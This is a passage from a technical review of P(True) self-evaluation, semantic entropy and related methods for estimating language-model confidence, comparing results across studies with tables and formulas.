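| Overall accuracy | Accuracy among accepted answers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 80% | 91% | 11 |

The gap triples between the first row and the third, although the model is no better at verification. It then shrinks because fewer mistakes are left to remove. The gap should therefore grow as weak models get better at answering, even if their judgment stays the same.

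The Brier score can favor models that are nearly always wrong. On arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, the smaller models were wrong nearly every time, so they could get an excellent Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. A model that is right 2% of the time and always gives a P(True) of 0 has a Brier score of 0.02. A model that is right half the time and has a Brier score of 0.15 looks much worse, although its P(True) values contain far more information about which answers are correct.

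A fairer comparison is with the best constant score, which equals the model's accuracy $a$ and has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. The weak model does no better than this benchmark, which is about 0.02 in its case, while the stronger model's Brier score is 40% below its benchmark of 0.25. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out this effect of accuracy on the Brier score. It made the trend with model size look less promising than it was, so it doesn't account for their result.

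The cross-size test is better evidence that verification improves. When different models judged the same set of answers, the generator's accuracy was fixed, and larger models still had higher AUROCs. Larger models were also better at judging their own answers, even though their answers are harder to judge. These results establish that verification improved with size, but not that it improved faster than generation, because accuracy and AUROC are not on a common scale.

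### Later tests of the claim

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on newer base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each question they sampled 128 answers, had the same model score them, and discarded those with low scores. They called the resulting change in accuracy the generation-verification gap. They also computed a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement.

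On math problems, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, but only under some verification methods. The absolute gap showed no similar trend. The growth was clearest when the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a score. Using the probability of the word "Correct", which is nearly the same as P(True), was less stable and sometimes brought no gain even for models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. Almost no method produced a gain for the smallest models.

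Results differed on factual questions. On the Natural Questions benchmark, the Qwen2 models' accuracy rose from 14% at 1.5 billion parameters to 41% at 72 billion, but filtering by the probability of "Correct" changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size. Song and colleagues argue that verification adds little on such questions because recognizing a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

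This result is compatible with P(True)'s success on TriviaQA because the two studies measured different things. Song and colleagues compared answers to the same question, while the 2022 results pooled answers to many questions. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on another, and score every answer to the first 0.9 and every answer to the second 0.1. Keeping only the answers scored 0.9 would raise accuracy from 50% to 90%, and the AUROC would be 0.90, but the score couldn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. P(True) can therefore be useful for deciding when to trust a model even if the model is no better at checking facts than at producing them.

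*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between accuracy among accepted answers and overall accuracy, the same gap Kadavath and colleagues had reported. It found that models gained least when they verified their own answers, and that more accurate models did not gain more. One possible reason is that newer reasoning models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The shrinking room for improvement in the table above may also contribute. The verifiers wrote out reasoning and gave a yes-or-no verdict, so the study is evidence about the general claim, not about P(True) as a score.

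Whether a model is better at verifying a fact than at stating it may depend on how much it has been trained on that fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. At one stage, the models could verify the facts well above chance but almost never stated them correctly. With more training, their ability to state the facts usually caught up.

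GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar progression on real facts. On the lottery numbers, which few texts repeat, neither model reached the stage where both abilities are strong. On stock prices, which many texts cover, the models reached it for earlier years than on basketball scores. If this holds generally, verification is the stronger ability for facts that appear only a few times in a model's training data, and it loses that advantage for facts that appear often. A larger model with more training data could then have a bigger gap on obscure questions and a smaller one on common questions.

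### Limits of the 2022 study and results on other base models

Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that they had studied only five tasks with generated answers, and that their findings might not apply to models trained further. Apart from a brief test of preference-tuned models, all their experiments used base models. They also did not address whether a model could learn to deceive and deliberately misreport its confidence.

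Another limit is that the study did not distinguish between the truth and what people say. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human text, so a false claim may get a high P(True) because most people believe it. The distinction would matter most for a model that had learned something people did not know.

P(True) worked less well in tests on other base models. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, reimplemented it on open OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. It predicted whether answers were correct less well than their own measure, which is based on how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) tested the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on four question-answering benchmarks. In most cases, rejecting answers based on P(True) was no better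 than rejecting them at random.

The benchmark's explanation is that these two models may be too small. The MMLU results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues partly support this, since none of their three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters improved on a constant score by more than 8%. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved on it by only 4%, so size can't be the whole explanation. Kapikiran and colleagues also found no systematic dependence on size in the newer models they tested.

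A small model may also have more information about its answers than a simple verification prompt reveals. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B could predict how another model would grade their open-ended responses. The models could largely do this before being trained to do so, and training on 160 examples was enough to improve their calibration on new questions. Other language models did all the grading, so the study measured agreement with those models rather than with people.

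## Showing the model several of its own answers

A basic verification prompt shows the model only one proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version that includes other answers the model gave to the same question. This improved P(True) on questions with short answers. Later studies that added sampled answers got mixed results. Another method measures how much the sampled answers agree, without asking the model to judge any of them.

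### Five samples in one prompt

The model first answers the question five times at a temperature of 1. The researcher lists all five answers under the question as "brainstormed ideas", then repeats one of them as the "possible answer" and asks the model whether it is true or false.

Two of the worked examples in the 2022 prompt show what such lists look like when the samples agree and when they scatter.

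| Question | Five samples | Answer to judge | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 + 4 | 37, 37, 40, 36, 37 | 37 | True |
| 33 × 849 | 28,347; 1,490; 27,488; 3,409; 34,561 | 28,347 | False |

The correct product is 28,017, so 28,347 is a plausible-looking mistake. If the prompt shows only that number, there is little reason to doubt it without redoing the multiplication. In the full list, all five answers differ, so at most one can be right.

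A simple calculation shows how much evidence a few repeats can carry. Suppose a model is right half the time. When the judged answer is right, each of the other four samples repeats it with a probability of 0.6, and when it is wrong, with a probability of 0.3. If the samples are independent and *k* of the four repeat the answer, the odds that it is right are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{4-k}$$

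| Repeats among the other four samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is right | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The list also lets the model compare the answer it is judging with alternatives. In another 2022 example, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and the model has to judge Monroe. Comparing Monroe with Jefferson may be easier than judging Monroe alone.

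Neither kind of evidence helps when a model makes the same mistake every time. If all five samples named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the list would contain no other answer, and the agreement would count in favor of the wrong one.

### Clear gains only on short answers

Kadavath and colleagues found that, with the fixed six-example prompt, the samples improved performance significantly on TriviaQA, Lambada and arithmetic, but helped less on GSM8K's written solutions and HumanEval's programs. Combining the samples with 20 examples from the task gave the best Brier score on all five tasks. They did not report results for the 20 examples without the samples, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

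The weaker results on long answers make sense, because two correct programs can have almost no lines in common, and the model would have to work out what each one does before it could tell whether they agree. Correct programs can also differ in substance. In a separate test, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and used their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, to predict which questions the model could answer. This worked less well on HumanEval as models got larger, because the larger models often wrote a variety of correct programs.

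### What the worked examples teach

In the version of P(True) with worked examples, each example contains a question, several sampled answers, a proposed answer and a label marking the proposed answer as right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that the model learns from these examples in the prompt that answers which vary widely in meaning are probably wrong. If so, P(True) is partly a learned measure of agreement among the sampled answers.

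The fixed prompt from 2022 fits this reading closely. The proposed answer appears three times among the five samples in each of the three examples marked true, and only once in each of the three marked false. A model could therefore judge all six correctly just by counting repeats.

Kossen and colleagues also found that P(True) usually performed about as well when the examples came from a different task. This could be because the model learns a general rule about variety from the examples, which would apply to biology as well as trivia. It could also mean that the content of the examples matters little. A sharper test would be to use examples in which the scattered answers are right and the repeated ones wrong, and check whether repeated answers then get a lower P(True).

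### Measuring agreement from outside

If agreement among the sampled answers is the useful signal, a researcher can measure it directly. Kuhn and colleagues do this with semantic entropy, the entropy of the answers' meanings rather than their wording.

The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and adds up the probabilities in each group. To decide whether two answers belong together, a smaller language model checks whether each one implies the other in the context of the question. With $p(c)$ for the probability of a group $c$, the semantic entropy is

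$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with the capital of France. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two mean the same thing and form one group with a probability of 0.9, so the entropy falls to 0.33. A later variant uses each group's share of the samples instead of token probabilities.

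The samples carry information about correctness. When the largest OPT model that Kuhn and colleagues tested answered a TriviaQA question ten times, its answers had 1.9 different meanings on average if its main answer was right and 3.9 if it was wrong. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy raised it to 0.83. At very low sampling temperatures, the samples vary too little to show the model's uncertainty, and at very high ones they become nonsense. Semantic entropy worked best at 0.5, half the temperature used for the 2022 lists.

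Unlike semantic entropy, which gives each question a single score, P(True) scores each answer separately. For the list of presidents, semantic entropy would be the same whether the answer being judged was Jefferson or Monroe, but P(True) could be high for one and low for the other. The comparisons below judge only one main answer per question, so they don't test this advantage of P(True).

Kuhn and colleagues used P(True) as a baseline, with comparison samples and ten worked examples. On TriviaQA, this baseline did so much worse than the other methods that they left it off their main chart to keep the scale readable. Their models were weaker than Anthropic's, and they lacked the computing capacity for 20 examples.

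Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, with one-sentence answers. The P(True) prompt again included the list of sampled answers, along with up to 20 worked examples where they fitted. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 and P(True) had 0.698.

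P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might become more competitive for very capable models. They tested GPT-4 on 150 factual claims from biographies it had written, and the variant of semantic entropy that needs no probabilities still had a substantially higher AUROC than P(True). The remaining claims were slightly more accurate under P(True) only once the 20% of claims with the least confidence had been set aside.

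Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, used the same P(True) procedure with one of the older models and two newer ones. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four datasets, with semantic entropy calculated from each group's share of the samples.

| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy, 2 samples | Semantic entropy, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
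| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

With Llama 2, P(True) was below chance on every dataset, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. With Mistral Small, the largest of the three models, P(True) did better than two-sample semantic entropy and worse than the five-sample version on all four datasets. Semantic entropy's performance hardly varied between models, so most of the change in the gap between the two methods came from P(True).

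P(True) did better than semantic entropy more often in a test of stronger models. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for GPT-4.1's answers, P(True) had the higher AUROC on three of four datasets, by 0.07 to 0.27. Semantic entropy's was higher by 0.12 on the fourth. The results were similar for GPT-4.1 mini, but for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three models, each method did better on two datasets. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) tested models that take audio as input and found that semantic entropy was more consistent and P(True) was competitive, but their ranking changed between models and datasets.

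These results support the 2024 suggestion that P(True) improves relative to other methods as models become more capable. They don't establish that the comparison samples are the reason, because none of these studies compared P(True) with and without them.

### Choosing among candidates

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, also used sampled answers to choose which answer to give. They drew four candidates per question at a temperature of 1, removed duplicates and tested several ways of choosing and scoring an answer.

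Sample and Select presents the candidate answers to the model as lettered options. The model picks one, and the probability of that letter becomes the confidence score. This lets the model compare answers, but the score depends on what else is on the list. If three candidates are right, each may get only about a third of the probability. If none is right, the model still has to choose one, and that answer's score can be high. The order of the options can also matter, although Ren and colleagues' results changed little when they averaged over every possible order.

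Sample and Eval applies P(True) to each candidate separately, using one verification prompt per candidate, and keeps the candidate with the highest probability of "yes". A variant also shows the other candidates in each prompt, as the 2022 list does. The hybrid method chooses an answer using the lettered list, discards the score from that step, and then scores the chosen answer alone with a verification prompt.

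Both Sample and Select and the hybrid can also include "none of the above" as an option. The final answer must still be one of the real candidates, but the higher the probability of "none of the above", the lower the confidence in that answer. Sample and Select ranks answers by this probability alone, while the hybrid subtracts it from the probability of "yes".

In an example from Kapikiran and colleagues, who later tested the same methods, GPT-4.1 was asked which US state produces the most peaches. It gave three differently worded answers naming California, which is correct, and one naming Georgia. When it judged each answer separately, it gave the California answers scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, and the Georgia answer 0.42. On the lettered list, it gave the first California answer a probability of about 0.90 and "none of the above" about 0.001. The hybrid score was therefore 0.99, and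 subtracting the probability of "none of the above" barely changed it.

Ren and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, and PaLM 2 on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize. The table gives the AUROCs. GPT-3's interface did not return the probabilities needed for "none of the above".

| Method | PaLM 2, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM 2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
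| Sample and Select | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sample and Select with "none of the above" | 0.73 | – | 0.50 |
| Sample and Eval | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sample and Eval with other candidates | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Hybrid | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |

The methods clearly differ only in the first column, where several scores are well above chance. In that column, judging an answer separately worked much better than reading the probability of its letter, though adding a "none of the above" option made up most of the difference. Showing the other candidates during a separate judgment lowered the AUROC by 0.05 in the first column. It raised the AUROC by 0.03 in the other two, but the values were still close to chance.

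### The same methods on newer models

Kapikiran and colleagues repeated these tests in September 2026 with five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B and Ministral-3-3B. They used TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. The models answered in free text, with four sampled candidates per question. GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers against a reference.

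Adding the other candidates to a separate judgment again made little difference to AUROC on average. It raised AUROC in seven of the 15 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in eight, with changes ranging from −0.065 to +0.063. On TruthfulQA, for example, GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.648 to 0.626 and Ministral's rose from 0.587 to 0.612.

Several differences from the 2022 experiments could explain why the gain disappeared. Ren's and Kapikiran's prompts contained no worked examples of how to judge an answer against a list of candidates. If Kossen and colleagues are right that such examples teach the model to rate an answer as less likely to be true when the candidates vary, the list should help less without them. Both studies also removed duplicate candidates, so the list showed less about how often an answer recurred. Repeats would have been rarer anyway, because many of the answers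 were full sentences.

The "None of the above" option had a more consistent effect. It raised the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons for GPT-4.1 and Ministral, the two models in the main results, and in 26 of 30 across all five models. The average gain was 0.07 for Sample and Select and 0.02 for the hybrid, which had less room to improve. Models chose this option too rarely in the 2022 tests, but here only its probability matters. A model that makes that probability too low on every question can still rank the questions correctly.

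In most of these comparisons, the methods select different answers, so a difference between their AUROCs reflects both the quality of the scores and the answers being scored. On TruthfulQA, 65% of GPT-4.1's single greedy answers were right, compared with 72% of those chosen by Sample and Eval and 74% of those chosen by Sample and Select. A method that replaces the obvious mistakes leaves subtler ones, so its AUROC can fall even if the model's judgment is no worse.

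Comparing Sample and Select with the hybrid avoids this problem when neither uses "none of the above", because both choose the same answer and differ only in how they score it. The hybrid had the higher AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations, and its average across all 15 was 0.11 higher. This is good evidence that a separate verdict ranks answers to different questions better than the probability of a letter on a list.

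The study also found that ranking quality did not rise steadily with model size. The table lists the models from largest to smallest, as ordered by Kapikiran and colleagues, with each model's highest accuracy on MMLU and its highest AUROC on each dataset under any method.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | AUROC, TruthfulQA | AUROC, MMLU | AUROC, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
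| GPT-OSS-120B | 65% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 36% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

On MMLU, the order of the models is the reverse of what the 2022 results would suggest, and the smallest model ranks its answers best. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a small model's confidence can be as reliable as a large one's, and that trying different self-evaluation methods may improve reliability more than switching to a bigger model.

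The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. Each AUROC is the best of nine, picked after the results were known, and some of the nine are answer likelihoods rather than self-evaluations. Each model is also judging its own answers, so a small model may get a high AUROC because its mistakes are easier to recognize. When the 2022 experiments controlled for this by having models of different sizes judge the same answers, the larger models did better. The newer results do show that a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at flagging its own mistakes, which is what matters when choosing a model to deploy.

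### The cost of extra answers

P(True) for a single answer needs one generated answer and one verification pass. The other methods need more answers, and some also need more verdicts.

| Method | Answers generated per question | Further steps |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), single answer | 1 | 1 verdict |
| P(True) with the 2022 list | 5 | 1 verdict |
| Sample and Select | 4 | 1 choice |
| Sample and Eval | 4 | 4 verdicts |
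| Hybrid | 4 | 1 choice and 1 verdict |
| Semantic entropy with 10 samples | 11, including the main answer | up to 45 pairs to compare |

The compute needed for generation grows in proportion to the number of answers, which matters most when the answers are long. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that P(True) takes 2 times the compute of a plain answer, while semantic entropy takes 6 times with five samples and 11 times with ten. It describes P(True) as the low-compute alternative for long open-ended answers, although the sampling methods ranked those answers better.

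Listing samples also makes the verification prompt longer, especially if every worked example has its own list. With ten samples per question, 20 examples would contain 200 sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues sometimes had to use fewer examples to fit the prompt within a model's input limit.

To avoid sampling many answers to each new question, Kossen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether semantic entropy would be high from a model's internal activations while it processed a single answer. This method requires extra samples only during training. In tests on short answers, the classifiers did not match semantic entropy or P(True), both of which used ten extra samples per question.

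## How P(True) relates to the likelihood of the answer

For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the likelihood $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$, and $P(\text{True} \mid x, y)$ is the probability that it judges $y$ to be true. These are probabilities of different events, so either can be high while the other is low.

### When the two are equal

Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, and let $b(y)$ be the model's belief that this answer is $y$. Since only one answer is right, the beliefs add up to 1. If each answer has only one wording and the model samples answers in proportion to its beliefs, the likelihood of $y$ is $b(y)$. If the model's verdict reports the same belief, P(True) is $b(y)$ as well:

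$$p(y \mid x) = b(y) = P(\text{True} \mid x, y)$$

A model that was 60% sure of an answer would give it in 60% of samples and assign it a P(True) of 0.6.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derive a relation that also covers questions with several right answers or wordings. They imagine an agent that draws a set of acceptable answers at random, according to its beliefs, and then gives one answer from that set. If the verdict reports the probability that $y$ is in the set, then

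$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{True} \mid x, y) \times s(y)$$

where $s(y)$ is the average share of the probability that $y$ receives when it is in the set. The two scores are equal when $s(y) = 1$, which means that $y$ never has a competitor. A share can't exceed 1, so this agent's likelihood for an answer is never higher than its P(True). Rodriguez and colleagues stress that language models are not such agents and have no consistent set of beliefs about a problem. The relation is useful as a standard of consistency against which to compare real models.

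### What drives them apart

When an answer can be worded in several ways, its probability is split among the wordings. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the name of a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, where "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct. If a model assigns 90% probability to that condition and uses "heart attack" four times out of five, the likelihoods of the two answers are 0.72 and 0.18, but P(True) can be 0.9 for both. Kadavath and colleagues point out that probability can also be split between an answer and more specific versions of it, such as "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

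When a question has several right answers, the likelihood of each one is also lower. For example, a model might be asked to name a composite number up to 100. There are 74, so a model that knows them all and names one at random gives each a likelihood of 1/74, or about 0.014, but its P(True) for each can be close to 1. A model that can't tell which numbers are composite and names any integer from 1 to 100 at random gives each a likelihood of 0.010, almost the same. If it knew only that 74 of the numbers are composite, its P(True) would be 0.74 for both the composite 51 and the prime 53. Kadavath and colleagues credit this question to Owain Evans and use it to make a related point, that a model guessing at random would be right about three times in four and so could appear to know much of the answer.

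A longer answer has a lower likelihood even when every token is easy to predict. With a probability of 0.95 per token, an answer of two tokens has a likelihood of 0.90, one of 20 tokens has 0.36, and one of 200 tokens has 0.00004. Averaging the log-probabilities and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.95 in all three cases, but this average can barely reflect a single doubtful word. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the twentieth, perhaps a date, has 0.05, the average is still 0.85.

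In a real example from Rodriguez and colleagues, the task was to rewrite a sentence as an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model gave a short, generic email with too few placeholders a higher likelihood than a longer one that followed the instruction, but its verdicts correctly ranked the longer one higher.

The likelihood can also be higher than the belief if the model favors its preferred answer more strongly than its beliefs warrant. Suppose the beliefs in three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising them to the power 2.5 and renormalizing gives likelihoods of 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, but the belief in the top answer is still 0.6, so an accurate P(True) would also be 0.6. For one-token answers, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.4. Preference tuning can sharpen a model's probabilities in a similar way.

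Sharpening preserves the ranking of answers to the same question, but it can change the ranking of answers across questions. Suppose a model's beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5 on one question, and 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on another. After the same sharpening, the top answer has a likelihood of 0.50 on the first question and 0.65 on the second, even though the model's belief was lower on the second. Sharpened likelihoods can therefore be worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as overconfident.

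The verdict can fail too, since a preference for the word "True" could turn a belief of 0.6 into a P(True) of 0.80.

P(True) and the likelihood of the answer can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Training text that repeats a myth might lead a model to state the myth in 90% of samples and give it a P(True) of 0.9. Agreement between the scores is evidence that the model is consistent, but adds little evidence that the answer is true.

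### Taking the wording out of the likelihood

An earlier study, *RankAlign* (2025), measured this gap as the correlation between the log-odds of the likelihood and the log-odds of the verdict over a range of candidate answers. Rodriguez and colleagues object that a perfectly consistent model could fail this test, because an answer with a rare wording has a low likelihood even if the model is sure the answer is right.

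Their remedy is to compare two likelihoods of the same string. One comes from a prompt that requests a right answer, and the other, $p'(y \mid x)$, from a prompt that requests a wrong one. For their idealized agent,

$$\frac{P(\text{True} \mid x, y)}{1 - P(\text{True} \mid x, y)} = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)} \times \frac{s'(y)}{s(y)}$$

where $s'(y)$ is the share that $y$ receives among wrong answers when the agent takes it to be wrong. "Heart attack" is a more common phrase than "myocardial infarction" under either request, so the difference largely cancels.

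In the composite-number example, the guessing model gives 51 a likelihood of 0.01 under both requests, so the formula's ratio of likelihoods is 1. The shares are 1/74 among right answers and 1/26 among wrong ones, which makes the odds 74/26 and P(True) 0.74, as before. Nobody can observe the shares in a real model, so Rodriguez and colleagues set the ratio of the shares to 1, which would give a P(True) of 0.5 in this example.

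In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) turn a similar comparison into a confidence score. They measure a statement's likelihood after a description of factual statements and again after a description of non-factual ones, then use Bayes' rule to convert the ratio of the two into a probability. They tested the score on 48,680 true and false statements about six topics, in eight languages. The table compares it with P(True) and with perplexity, a form of averaged likelihood.

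| Score | AUROC, English | AUROC, eight languages | ECE, eight languages | Brier score, eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| P(True), "True" alone | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| P(True), renormalized | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Contrast of two likelihoods | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Renormalizing over "True" and "False" raised P(True)'s average AUROC by 0.10, which strongly supports that step. The contrast ranked statements about as well as renormalized P(True) and was better calibrated, but its Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. In Hindi, its ECE was only 0.06 but its AUROC was 0.58, so it was well calibrated but had little ability to tell true statements from false ones. Perplexity's ECE and Brier score mean little, because Srey and colleagues had to rescale perplexity to fit between 0 and 1. The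 statements came from a dataset rather than from the models, which may find their own answers harder to judge.

### Likelihood and entropy in the 2022 study

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether likelihood predicts which questions a model can answer. They averaged the model's loss, the negative log-probability, over the tokens of its greedy answer. They didn't sum the loss because harder programming problems need longer programs, so the sum would partly measure length. On TriviaQA, right answers tended to have a lower loss. On HumanEval, the model rarely solved a problem in repeated attempts if its greedy program had a high loss.

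Their other baseline was the entropy of the model's answers, which is the average negative log-likelihood of the model's own samples:

$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[-\log p(A \mid Q)\right]$$

On HumanEval, entropy became less informative as larger models wrote more varied correct programs. If a model spreads its probability evenly over eight programs, the entropy is 2.08 nats whether all eight work or none does. A model that programs better has more acceptable answers, so each one's share $s(y)$ in the relation above shrinks.

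They also put 30 samples into one context and averaged the loss over all their tokens. This average is low when the samples repeat one another, and it had the same downward trend on HumanEval. P(True) doesn't require correct programs to resemble one another, although the model still has to judge whether a given program is correct.

### When answer frequencies are calibrated

Grouping answers by meaning keeps paraphrases from splitting an answer's probability, and for some models the resulting frequencies are well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same answer. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of groups but measures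 how spread out the responses are across them.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the pretraining objective. Suppose that, for each question in a set, a model puts 70% of its probability on answers with one meaning, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning on these questions would reduce the model's prediction loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They argue, without a full proof, that pretraining should already have made any such adjustments that are easy for the model to learn.

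An adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before writing its first word, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. This is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less plausible for a math problem that the model solves by writing out its reasoning, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. The argument also assumes training with the standard next-token loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or other preference tuning.

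More than 650 experiments matched these predictions. They covered Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on math, because their most common answer was usually right even when it made up a modest share of the samples.

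In a further test on GSM8K, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted this distribution well were also better calibrated, as they should be if the explanation is right.

When a question has one right answer, a base model's sampled answers appear roughly in proportion to its belief in them. A researcher could therefore use an answer's frequency in place of P(True), but this would require many samples per question. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help when a question has many right answers, since answers such as 51 and 52 have different meanings. Good calibration also doesn't establish that a measure discriminates well between right and wrong answers.

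### From errors in judging to errors in answering

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a base model's errors in generating text are tied to errors in classifying text as valid. They divide all plausible strings into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal{E}$. The classification test consists half of valid strings from the training distribution and half of errors drawn uniformly at random. A string counts as valid if the model's probability for it is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate on this "Is it valid?" test, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

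$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the strings above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small.

The proof counts the two types of misclassification. The model generates each error that passes the threshold with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. It gives too little probability to each valid string that fails the threshold. If $\delta$ is small, the missing probability must go to other strings below the threshold. Valid strings can receive at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of it, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each type of string makes up half the test.

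A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.003. With a misclassification rate of 20% and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the model would generate wrong birthdays at least 39% of the time. Under a related bound, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once.

The classifier in this theorem applies a threshold to the likelihood and doesn't use the model's judgment of the answer, so the result is not a bound on P(True). The inequality also implies that if a model seldom generates errors, its likelihoods separate valid strings from random errors well. This is easier than using P(True) to detect errors the model sampled, because the model already assigns those errors relatively high likelihood.

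### A direct comparison on multiple-choice questions

Phalod tested whether P(True) adds enough to likelihood to justify a second pass through the model. The test used five small open models and two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA. Each model scored the full text of every option by both its summed and its averaged log-likelihood. A softmax over the options turned these scores into probabilities, and the top option's probability served as the confidence. P(True) came from a separate prompt about the option with the highest averaged likelihood.

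The table gives AUROCs under the default verification prompt, and the accuracy of the options chosen by averaged likelihood.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | P(True) | Averaged likelihood | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 60% | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 53% | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 |
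| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 28% | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
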